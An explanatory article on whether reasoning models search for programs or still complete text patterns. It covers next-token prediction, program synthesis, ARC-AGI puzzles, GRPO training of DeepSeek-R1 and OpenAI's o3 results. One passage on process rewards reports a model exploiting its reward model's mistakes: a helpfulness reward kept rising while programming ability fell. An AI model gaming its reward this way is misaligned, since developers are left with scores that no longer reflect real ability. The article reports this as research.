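# Whether reasoning models synthesise programs or still complete patterns

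## Next-token prediction, program synthesis and the puzzles used to compare them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since late 2024, their developers have offered a newer kind, called reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so makes whatever led to them more likely. Reasoning models can solve many puzzles that earlier language models could not. In the best-known case, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved most of a set of grid puzzles whose author had meant them to resist memorised answers.

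Researchers disagree about what a reasoning model does when it solves a new puzzle. Some think it searches for a procedure that fits the puzzle and then carries out that procedure, which computer scientists call program synthesis. Others think it continues a text in a likely way, as language models always have, but is more likely to produce the right continuation. Some people hold that both descriptions can be true of the same model. Deciding between these accounts requires a fairly exact understanding of both processes and of the puzzles.

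### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are mostly words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the probability of a whole response r to a prompt p as a product with one factor per token:

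P(r | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(r_L | p, r₁, …, r_{L−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the response so far. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first token of a two-token answer, and 0.5 to the second given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that for every way of producing text there is, in principle, a next-token predictor that reproduces it. Even a mathematician who plans a whole proof before typing it has, at each point, some probability of typing each next word. So the formula fixes the order in which text comes out but leaves open what happens between one token and the next. It also doesn't guarantee that any real network of limited size can come close to a perfect predictor.

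"Next-token prediction" also names a way of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's numerical weights to raise the sum of log P(next token | text so far) over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, meaning a language model that has been pretrained on text but has not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes what it has learned as an approximation to the distribution of language given a context, rather than a table of ready-made completions. Later training changes the same weights.

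Training and generation can fail separately. During pretraining, the network receives the correct text up to the token it must predict, and Bachmann and Nagarajan show that this can teach a shortcut. In their test, several paths run outward from the central node of a graph, and the model must write out the path that ends at a given goal. After the first step, the network can find each node by looking up a single edge, and it learns to do this. The first step requires looking ahead to the goal, which the network fails to learn, even for graphs generated the same way as the training graphs. This failure comes from the training signal, which reinforcement learning replaces. Reasoning models still generate text one token at a time, so the dispute over them is mostly about generation.

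A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one, so it draws its answer a from P(a | p, c), where p is the prompt and c is the chain of thought. For example, if a model computing 17 × 24 has already written that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add them to get 408, which is easier than producing 408 at once.

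People often say that language models are "just" next-token predictors. Lin accepts this as a description of how base models learn, but not as a complete account of the systems companies build from them. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects instead that the slogan understates what models are to their users, such as a joke teller or a source of advice. That may be true, but it has no bearing on how a model computes an answer.

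### Searching for a program

*Program Synthesis*, a survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), defines program synthesis as automatically finding a program that does what a user wants, as expressed by a set of constraints. A synthesiser usually has to search for the program, whereas a compiler translates a full description line by line.

Program synthesis needs a specification, a space of possible programs, a procedure for searching that space, and a verifier that accepts or rejects the programs found. The specification can be a logical formula, a description in ordinary language or a handful of input-output examples. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, has all four components. When a user types "Smith, J." next to "John Smith", that pair is the specification. The space is a small language built for rearranging strings, and the search handles large sets of programs together instead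 of one by one. The user acts as the verifier by glancing down the column to check that the other names are right. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of synthesis methods, gives the user the same role whenever examples are the only specification.

Program synthesis has two recurring difficulties. The first is the size of the search, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Gulwani and colleagues reported that the best system in 2017 for finding shorter versions of a given function could explore a space of 10^79 programs, but finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard function for fingerprinting files, would mean exploring 10^5943. The second is ambiguity, because many programs can fit the same example. Millions of FlashFill programs may turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", but most of them fit that one name without doing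 what the user meant.

A verifier helps with ambiguity when it can give a counterexample as well as reject a program. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the search proposes "return the first number", which is right for the list 7, 2. A good verifier returns a counterexample such as 1, 5, for which the proposal gives 1 instead of 5. The synthesiser adds the counterexample to the specification and searches again. If two candidates remain, it can look for a distinguishing input, which is one on which their outputs differ.

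Machine-learning researchers draw a related contrast between induction and transduction. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) define induction as finding a function f that approximately maps the example inputs to their outputs, f(x_train) ≈ y_train, and then using it to predict the output for a new input, f(x_test). Transduction predicts that output directly from the examples and the new input, without constructing an explicit f. A transductive model always has an answer, but only induction allows a check before answering, by running f on the examples.

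### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Much of the argument relies on one series of tests. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then receives a new input grid and has two attempts to produce exactly the right output. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) write in *ARC Prize 2024* that every task follows a different rule and requires no knowledge beyond what small children understand about objects, shapes and counting.

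*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, describes some typical tasks. In one, the solver must extract a coloured checkerboard pattern from a grey background. In another, the solver must draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around red line segments that serve as mirrors. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but has deeper rules, often with several steps that depend on each other. People need about 30 seconds for an average task in the first version and about 300 seconds for one in the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

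ARC-AGI-3 drops the example pairs. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. A model under test is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out the controls and the aim by trying things.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Ten members of the public try each game, and for every level the ARC Prize Foundation takes a good but not exceptional human action count, h, as the baseline. A model that completes the level in a actions earns (h/a)², capped a little above the human level. If the baseline is ten actions, a model that takes twenty earns 25% of the credit, and one that takes fifty earns 4%. Later levels weigh more than early ones. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before a move, and the foundation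 still counts one action. The score therefore penalises blind trial and error in the game but doesn't limit search inside the chain of thought.

### One puzzle, three ways

Here is an invented puzzle in the older format, much smaller than most real ones. Digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

```
example 1                example 2                new
input       output       input       output       input
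0 3 0 0 0   0 3 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0    0 0 8 0 0
0 3 0 0 0   0 3 0 0 0    0 0 0 6 0   0 0 0 6 0    5 0 8 0 0
0 3 0 2 0   0 3 0 0 0    4 0 0 6 0   0 0 0 6 0    5 0 8 0 2
```

The hidden rule is "keep only the tallest bar", so the right answer has the column of 8s and nothing else.

A model can print the grid directly, which is called transduction. It produces the fifteen digits one at a time, each from a probability distribution that depends on the examples, the new input and the digits already produced. Every digit must be right for an exact match. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the chance of an error-free response of L tokens, each with error probability ε, at roughly (1 − ε)^L. With a 1% error rate per cell, the chance is about 86% for this grid and about one in 8,500 for a full 30-by-30 grid. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors cluster in the difficult cells.

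Alternatively, the model first writes the rule in words: find the column with the most coloured cells and blank out all the others. It then applies the rule. The first column has two coloured cells, the third has three and the fifth has one, so the third stays. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suggest reading a chain of thought in this way, as a "natural language program". As in induction, a rule comes before the output, but the model carries out the rule itself instead of passing it to a separate interpreter, so it may state the right rule and then miscount. If it tests the rule on the examples, it also does that by writing text.

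In the third version the model writes code. Suppose its first attempt keeps the leftmost bar. Run on example 1, that function gives the right output; on example 2 it keeps the 4 and loses the 6s, so the surrounding software discards it. A later attempt reads:

```python
def solve(grid):
    columns = list(zip(*grid))
    heights = [sum(cell != 0 for cell in col) for col in columns]
    tallest = heights.index(max(heights))
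    return [[cell if c == tallest else 0 for c, cell in enumerate(row)]
            for row in grid]
```

This one reproduces both example outputs, so the software keeps it and runs it on the new grid. The method has all four parts of program synthesis: the example pairs are the specification, Python functions are the program space, repeated sampling is the search, and the interpreter's comparison is the verifier. Ryan Greenblatt used this method on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and Chollet and colleagues report that he had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write thousands of Python programs per task. GPT-4o wrote each program one token at a time, so the search in this clear example of program synthesis runs on next-token prediction.

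Systems can also combine the approaches. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) presents one that describes a puzzle's pattern in words and then turns the description into a Python function.

Whether a model writes a program or predicts the output grid directly affects which puzzles it solves. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same small language model on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write programs and the other to predict grids. On 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the first solved 18.8% and the second 15.3%. Using the second model only when no program from the first fitted the examples raised the score to 26.5%, because each model solved tasks that the other missed. The program-writing model did better at exact calculation and at combining several concepts, while the grid-predicting model did better at fuzzier perceptual patterns.

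### What a correct grid shows

Someone who sees only the final grid, with its column of 8s, can rule out luck, since there are 10^15 ways to fill fifteen cells with ten values. They can learn little else from it, because all three routes produce the same fifteen digits.

It also does not identify the rule. "Keep the colour that fills the most cells" fits both examples and gives the same answer for the new input. A grid with one bar of 8s three cells high and two separate bars of 2s, each two cells high, would distinguish the two rules, because the tallest-bar rule keeps the 8s and the colour rule keeps the 2s. Even a rule written out in Python can match all the examples and be wrong. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that matched all the examples of a task got the test output wrong. Their count cannot include programs that, like the colour rule here, are wrong in general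 but happen to be right on the test.

The grid also doesn't show what the model had seen in training. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, used the benchmark's number-to-colour mapping in its chain of thought, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The foundation considered this strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC data. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles might produce the column of 8s while having to work out very little that is new.

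The argument about reasoning models therefore conflates three questions: what form the output takes, what computation produces it, and how the model acquired that computation. Anyone can see whether the output is a bare grid, a rule in words or a Python function, but its form doesn't reveal the computation. A model that prints only the grid may have counted the height of every column somewhere in its layers, and a model that writes out the tallest-bar rule may have produced the grid by its resemblance to other grids, without using the written rule. The model may have tried several rules while answering and dropped those that failed the examples, or it may have learned the tallest-bar rule in training and only had to recognise where it applied. The statement that a model predicts the next token describes how the output arrives, one piece at a time, so it isn't evidence against the claim that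 the model synthesises a program, which concerns the computation and its origin.

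## How outcome rewards train a model and how it searches when answering

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check and have the model attempt each one several times. They then adjust its weights to make the attempts with right answers more probable. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, not the working. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of RLVR, contrasts RLVR with training on human preferences, which relies on people's costly and subjective judgements.

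The Chinese company DeepSeek described its use of RLVR in detail in a January 2025 preprint about its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of that account, appeared in *Nature* that September.

How the model's answers are checked depends on the subject. Guo and colleagues' supplement lists 26,000 maths problems. For each one, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning still earned the full reward. For programming contests, the program ran the model's code on hidden test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

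### From eight answers to one update

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, and the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

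A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the standard deviation this way, dividing the sum of squared deviations by G, the number of answers. Some researchers divide by G − 1, which gives advantages of about +1.62 and −0.54.

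When a share p of the group is right, each right answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). One success among 16 answers gets +3.87, while 15 successes among 16 get +0.26 each. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly. If no answer is right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all the answers are right, as *Know What You Know* (2026) points out.

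The model learns only from answers it wrote itself, which limits what it can learn. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success. At once in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%. Practice on easier problems may raise those odds, so a problem that yields no correct answers early in training can become useful later. Finding out whether training lets a model solve problems the base model could not requires experiments that compare the two over many attempts.

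All the tokens in an answer share one advantage. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 first writes that 17 × 4 is 58, then corrects this to 68 and finishes with 408. The update makes the slip more probable along with the correction. The slip should appear more often in failures than in successes, so training on many samples makes it less probable.

### The objective, with its clip and penalty

GRPO changes the weights θ to raise this quantity, which Guo and colleagues give for whole answers:

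J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ]

E is the average over questions and groups. The ratio ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q) is the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the older version that generated it. The ratio starts at 1. If a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and training makes it 10 per cent more probable, its contribution rises from 1.73 to 1.90. *DeepSeekMath* applies the same formula token by token and averages over the length of the answer.

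The ratio is necessary because the model keeps changing after it writes the answers it trains on. In each round, DeepSeek's model wrote 8,192 answers, which the company split into 16 batches, updating the model once per batch. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it wrote the answers.

Clipping limits how far an update can go on old samples. If ε is 0.2, making a right answer more likely brings no further gain once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes 1.2, and making a wrong answer less likely brings none once its ratio falls below 0.8. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10. This put the bounds at −9 and 11, and the lower one had no effect because a ratio of probabilities is never negative. Guo and colleagues report that a tighter clip can remove the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a looser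 one may make training unstable.

The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. DeepSeek estimates the distance as x − log x − 1, where x = π_ref / π_θ. This is zero when the two models agree and about 0.19 for a token whose probability has doubled. With β at 0.001, the penalty is tiny next to an advantage of 1.73. When the reference is fixed, theorists can write the ideal result of training as a reweighted version of it. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which ties the final model much less closely to the base model.

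The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation. According to Guo and colleagues' supplement, PPO nearly matched GRPO on a set of maths problems after careful tuning. The supplement also explains that the reward is hard to predict partway through a long chain of thought because the model may later retract what it wrote at the start.

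### Grading the steps instead of the answer

Process rewards are grades for each step of the working, usually given by another model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that takes a question and a response and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model grades each step, given the question and the steps before it.

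*DeepSeekMath* describes how GRPO can use a grade for each step of a solution. GRPO normalises the grades across the group, then gives each token the sum of the grades for its own step and all later ones. For example, if a three-step solution has normalised grades of +0.8, −1.0 and −0.6, tokens in the first step get −0.8, those in the second get −1.6 and those in the third get −0.6. The second step, where the solution went wrong, gets the largest penalty, whereas an outcome reward would give all three steps the same value.

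Grading each step gives more information than grading only the final answer, and early results favoured it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on the same solutions with different kinds of label, and those trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. But the experiment tested how well the reward models ranked finished solutions. A reward model that does this well may still fail as a training signal, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

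DeepSeek gave this as its main reason for keeping neural reward models, of either kind, out of its reasoning training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computation. DeepSeek's supplement shows the effect with a different grader, which scored helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

More recent work tries to make process rewards checkable. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) does this for chart reading. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds verifiable process supervision to GRPO and compares the two on several models. The addition raised the average score from 41.0 to 43.6 in one comparison and from 51.2 to 52.3 in another, with shorter answers in both. Another process-supervised method, S-GRPO, scored below plain GRPO in both comparisons, so grading steps doesn't always help.

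The choice of reward affects what we can learn from a model's working. A process grader trains the model to meet a standard for good steps. With outcome rewards, a habit such as checking a result can spread only because answers that include it are right more often. This is true whether the model picked up the habit from its pretraining text or found it by chance during training.

### What outcome rewards did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

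Guo and colleagues tested whether a model would develop long reasoning without human examples of it. They skipped the usual training on worked solutions and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, using GRPO with rewards from fixed rules. The model was prompted to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. It earned equally weighted rewards for accuracy and for using the required format, so the rewards did not depend only on outcomes, but neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

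Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with numerical answers for strong secondary-school students. In the *Nature* version, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On another set of maths problems, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

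The answers also grew longer throughout training, until the model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens of working. DeepSeek didn't reward length, but longer working was probably right more often, so GRPO reinforced it. The objective may also have lengthened answers without improving them, because the token-averaged version in *DeepSeekMath* penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. The formula in *Nature* doesn't include this averaging.

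Answer length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute the jump to this change. In one of their best-known observations, the word "wait", which often comes before the model reconsiders a step, was almost absent early in training and became common after about step 8,000. They describe this as an "aha moment" and a distinct change in how the model reasons, but it happened so close to the change of limit that the two are hard to separate.

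They also counted about ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so the count alone doesn't show that reflection took up a larger share of the text.

The base model's pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the supplement, this exposure lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Selection therefore plays a large role in DeepSeek's own explanation. Even so, selection among whole solutions raised the AIME score fivefold, and it can also favour general habits, such as trying a second method, that help with problems outside the training set.

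Memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the gain. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten tokens with test questions, although it concedes that this doesn't catch paraphrases. Its finished model, R1, solved 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after its training. Those problems may still have called for familiar methods.

### How training has changed since

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style before starting reinforcement learning. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's working to make these examples, and a language model rewrote more the same way. After this stage, R1 scored only 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and further rounds of examples and reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%.

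According to the supplement, R1's vivid, first-person reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's design and does not mean the model has acquired human-like intelligence. R1's chains of thought are therefore weaker evidence than R1-Zero's about what outcome rewards produce.

An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said R1 had been "quite influential". Papers from 2026 still start from GRPO but change parts of it. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists the related methods DAPO and GSPO as popular alternatives and allows different upper and lower clip bounds. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) drops the penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* compares its method with a version of GRPO that discourages the model from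 settling too early on a few ways of answering. Researchers have also applied RLVR beyond self-contained problems, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which trains small models to look things up. These papers are a better guide to open research than to what companies do with their largest models.

### Searching while answering

Reinforcement learning already involves a kind of search, because the model tries many answers and a checker picks out the good ones. Training stores the results in the weights, but the reference answers are not available when a user asks a new question. Test-time search uses computation to explore alternatives for that question. It takes four main forms.

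| Form | What it searches | What judges |
|---|---|---|
| One long chain | Ideas and corrections within a single text | The model, through the checks it writes |
| Many samples with a vote | Complete answers, written separately | How many samples agree |
| Samples ranked by a verifier | Complete answers, written separately | A test, an interpreter or a trained grader |
| Tree search | Unfinished solutions | A grader that estimates how promising each one is |

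In the puzzle with the coloured bars, a model using **one long chain** might write "keep the leftmost bar", notice that this fails on the second example and try a rule based on height instead. The failed attempt stays in the text and influences what the model writes next, but nothing outside the model checks its work.

In their supplement, Guo and colleagues report testing R1 on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. The model solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. We would expect this from a model that keeps trying until something works. But length alone can't confirm that R1 does this, since a model may also ramble when a problem is hard, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 sometimes overthinks easy questions.

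In **voting**, the model answers the same question many times, and software returns the most common answer. This raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, a gain that comes from the model and the voting software together. Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of the samples are right and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, a large enough vote will almost always succeed. If 40% of the samples instead share the same wrong answer, adding more samples makes failure more likely.

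GPT-4o, which doesn't write long working before it answers, gained much less. A vote over 64 samples raised its AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%, against 79.8% for R1 on a single attempt. On the 2024 competition problems, 16 samples per problem barely helped, even though they used more tokens than R1, so extra computation alone was not enough. But the comparison can't show that one long chain is a better form of search, because the two models were also trained differently. The vote also doesn't measure pass@k, which is how often at least one of the samples is right.

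A **verifier** can find a right answer that most samples miss. With the bar puzzle, running the sampled functions in Python would identify one that fits both examples, even if only one sample in a thousand did. Maths questions rarely come with such a test, so developers may train a grader to score complete solutions. But a weak grader may score a persuasive wrong solution above a correct one, and drawing more samples produces more of these wrong solutions.

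In **tree search**, software extends an unfinished solution in several ways, scores the results and continues from the best. For the bar puzzle, the branches might begin with position, height and colour. Each score needs to estimate whether that path will eventually succeed. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a grader of finished solutions may score unfinished ones badly because it can overlook where they are heading. DeepSeek found the same prediction very hard for long chains under PPO, so tree search is probably a poor fit for a model that often revises its own working.

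DeepSeek has confirmed that R1 produces a single long chain of reasoning. Guo and colleagues contrast R1 with majority voting and with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses repeated trial runs to decide which branches to explore, and they say that R1 adjusts the length of its working to the problem. Their account covers a model from January 2025, so it doesn't settle how the commercial systems of 2026 work. A user who receives one answer can't tell whether the company's software ran one chain or chose among many.

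## The case that reasoning models synthesise programs in natural language

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made the best-known case that reasoning models synthesise programs. He made it in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (20 December 2024), which reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had solved most of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

### Stored programs and new ones

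Chollet describes an ordinary language model as a store of millions of "vector programs", small procedures that it learns from human-written text and holds as numbers in its weights. A prompt selects one of these programs, and the model applies it to the input.

Chollet calls retrieving a stored program and applying it "memorize, fetch, apply". With the right training data, this method can produce any level of skill at a familiar task, but it fails when the model has no stored program that fits. A new task requires a stock of reusable parts and the ability to combine them into a new program. He thought language models had more than enough parts but had long been unable to combine them, and that OpenAI's o1 and o3 could.

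A model given the puzzle with the coloured bars may have stored procedures for counting the coloured cells in a column, finding the largest of several numbers and blanking out cells. None of them solves the puzzle alone, but the sequence "count each column, find the largest count, blank out the other columns" does. On Chollet's account, a reasoning model composes that sequence in its chain of thought and then carries it out, so the chain is the new program and the language model is its interpreter. The model finds the program by searching among possible chains, using what it learned in pretraining to choose which ones to try.

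Chollet's evidence was the history of scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 5% in 2024. The Decoder reported that he later added GPT-4.5, which was larger still and reached only about 10%. Simple enumeration of possible programs had reached as much as 50% years before, so search had worked better than scale on these puzzles. Scores then rose quickly with the models that OpenAI trained to reason. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an issue of the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives figures from ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop: 21% for o1-preview, 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 pro.

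### The o3-preview test

ARC Prize now calls the version it tested o3-preview, because OpenAI later released a different model as o3. The main test used 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to companies' servers to test their models. OpenAI chose two settings, 6 samples per puzzle and 1,024. The last column is the total tokens divided by the number of puzzles and by the number of samples per puzzle.

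| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 55,800 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 55,700 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about 46,300 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | about 23,200 |

ARC Prize estimates that the semi-private runs cost about $27 per puzzle for 6 samples and $4,560 for 1,024, based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. It had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The prompt for o3-preview was short, and the blogger thezvi quotes its central instruction in *o3, Oh My*: "Find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid."

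The score may not show that o3-preview wrote new programs, because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles. An OpenAI employee replied that these were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had done no extra training on such puzzles at the end. ARC Prize never tested a version of the model trained without the 300 puzzles.

Direct training on ARC-AGI puzzles can't explain all of o3's improvement. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't train the version of o3 released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI, although the model had probably been exposed to some of the public puzzles. That version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, far above GPT-4o's 5%. The gap between 53% and the earlier version's 75.7% could come from direct training, the released version's smaller computing budget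 or other changes to the model.

The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, whose rules have more steps than those in ARC-AGI-1, so any ability it had to combine parts was limited. Later models scored higher, and by December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%.

Some of the jump may also have come from reading the grids better. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas enlarged puzzles by duplicating every row and column, which leaves the rule about as difficult. The small reasoning model o1-mini solved 80% fewer puzzles when they were enlarged. If earlier models often inferred the rule but misread the cells, part of o3-preview's gain had little to do with finding new programs. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 also didn't require a reasoning model. Chollet noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the benchmark's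 private puzzles.

### More samples of the same length

The token counts suggest that o3-preview used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle mainly because it produced many samples. On the semi-private puzzles, it wrote about 55,000 tokens per sample at both budgets. The larger budget used 171 times as many samples and, according to ARC Prize, 172 times as much computation, so almost all the extra computation went into more samples of about the same length. Chollet gave a more complicated explanation, that the model was exploring an enormous number of paths, with backtracking.

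A single tree search with 171 times the budget could have followed its best branches much further. The figures look more like many separate chains, followed by some way of choosing an answer. Interconnects reached the same conclusion and suggested that OpenAI took the most common answer. This isn't proof, since each sample could have contained a small tree search with its own fixed budget. Samples on the public puzzles were only half as long at the larger budget, which also complicates the comparison, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. But samples weren't longer at the larger budget on either set.

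The extra samples also raised the score less than their cost suggests. Six samples were enough for 75.7%, and the other 1,018 added 11.8 percentage points. If OpenAI used a vote, many of the extra samples may have added nothing. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), a vote over answers from Minerva, an older Google model, stopped improving before 100 samples. So the case for program search depends mostly on what happens inside a single chain of thought.

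### A tree or a single chain

Chollet said he could only speculate about how o3 worked. He guessed that it used a tree search similar to that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. The branches would be unfinished chains of thought, and a separate evaluator model would presumably estimate their worth.

The guess was influential. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted it and doubted that o3 still counted as a language model. When OpenAI announced o3, however, its researcher Nat McAleese called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said that o3 came from scaling up that training. OpenAI's Noam Brown also called longer thinking "a form of next-token prediction" in a 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*.

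OpenAI's graphs showing that accuracy rose with the computation used to answer had encouraged the idea that o1 had a built-in search. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) showed how such a graph could be produced without search, by sampling many answers, grouping them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group.

The most detailed public account of how OpenAI used o3's samples is its 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The paper compares two systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. The older system, o1-ioi, used a human-designed selection procedure. It wrote 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups partly with a trained scorer. It earned 213 points out of 600.

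For o3, OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, without an evaluator model to rank them. This earned 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The result shows that OpenAI could get strong results from o3 without the evaluator that Chollet had presumed. It doesn't show that o3 could pick out its best solution, because the contest's judge credited the best of the 50 submissions. Together with the token counts and the staff's statements, the result makes an AlphaZero-style search unlikely, although OpenAI has not published o3's design.

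One long chain of thought can count as search by the usual standards of computer science, even without a tree. Depth-first search also examines one path at a time, following an option until it fails, then returning to the last choice to try another. A chain of thought can do the same. ARC Prize (2025) quotes QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, as it checks the third output row to test whether "each input row is being duplicated three times in the output". The examples serve as the specification, rules in words are the program space, and the comparison with the third row is the verifier.

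A chain of thought searches less reliably than a depth-first program, which tracks which options it has tried and can try every one. A language model may return to a rule it has already rejected, overlook an obvious one or stop too early. Its chain also counts as a search only if its checks affect what it writes next. If QwQ would have given the same answer whatever it found in the third row, the check was not part of a search.

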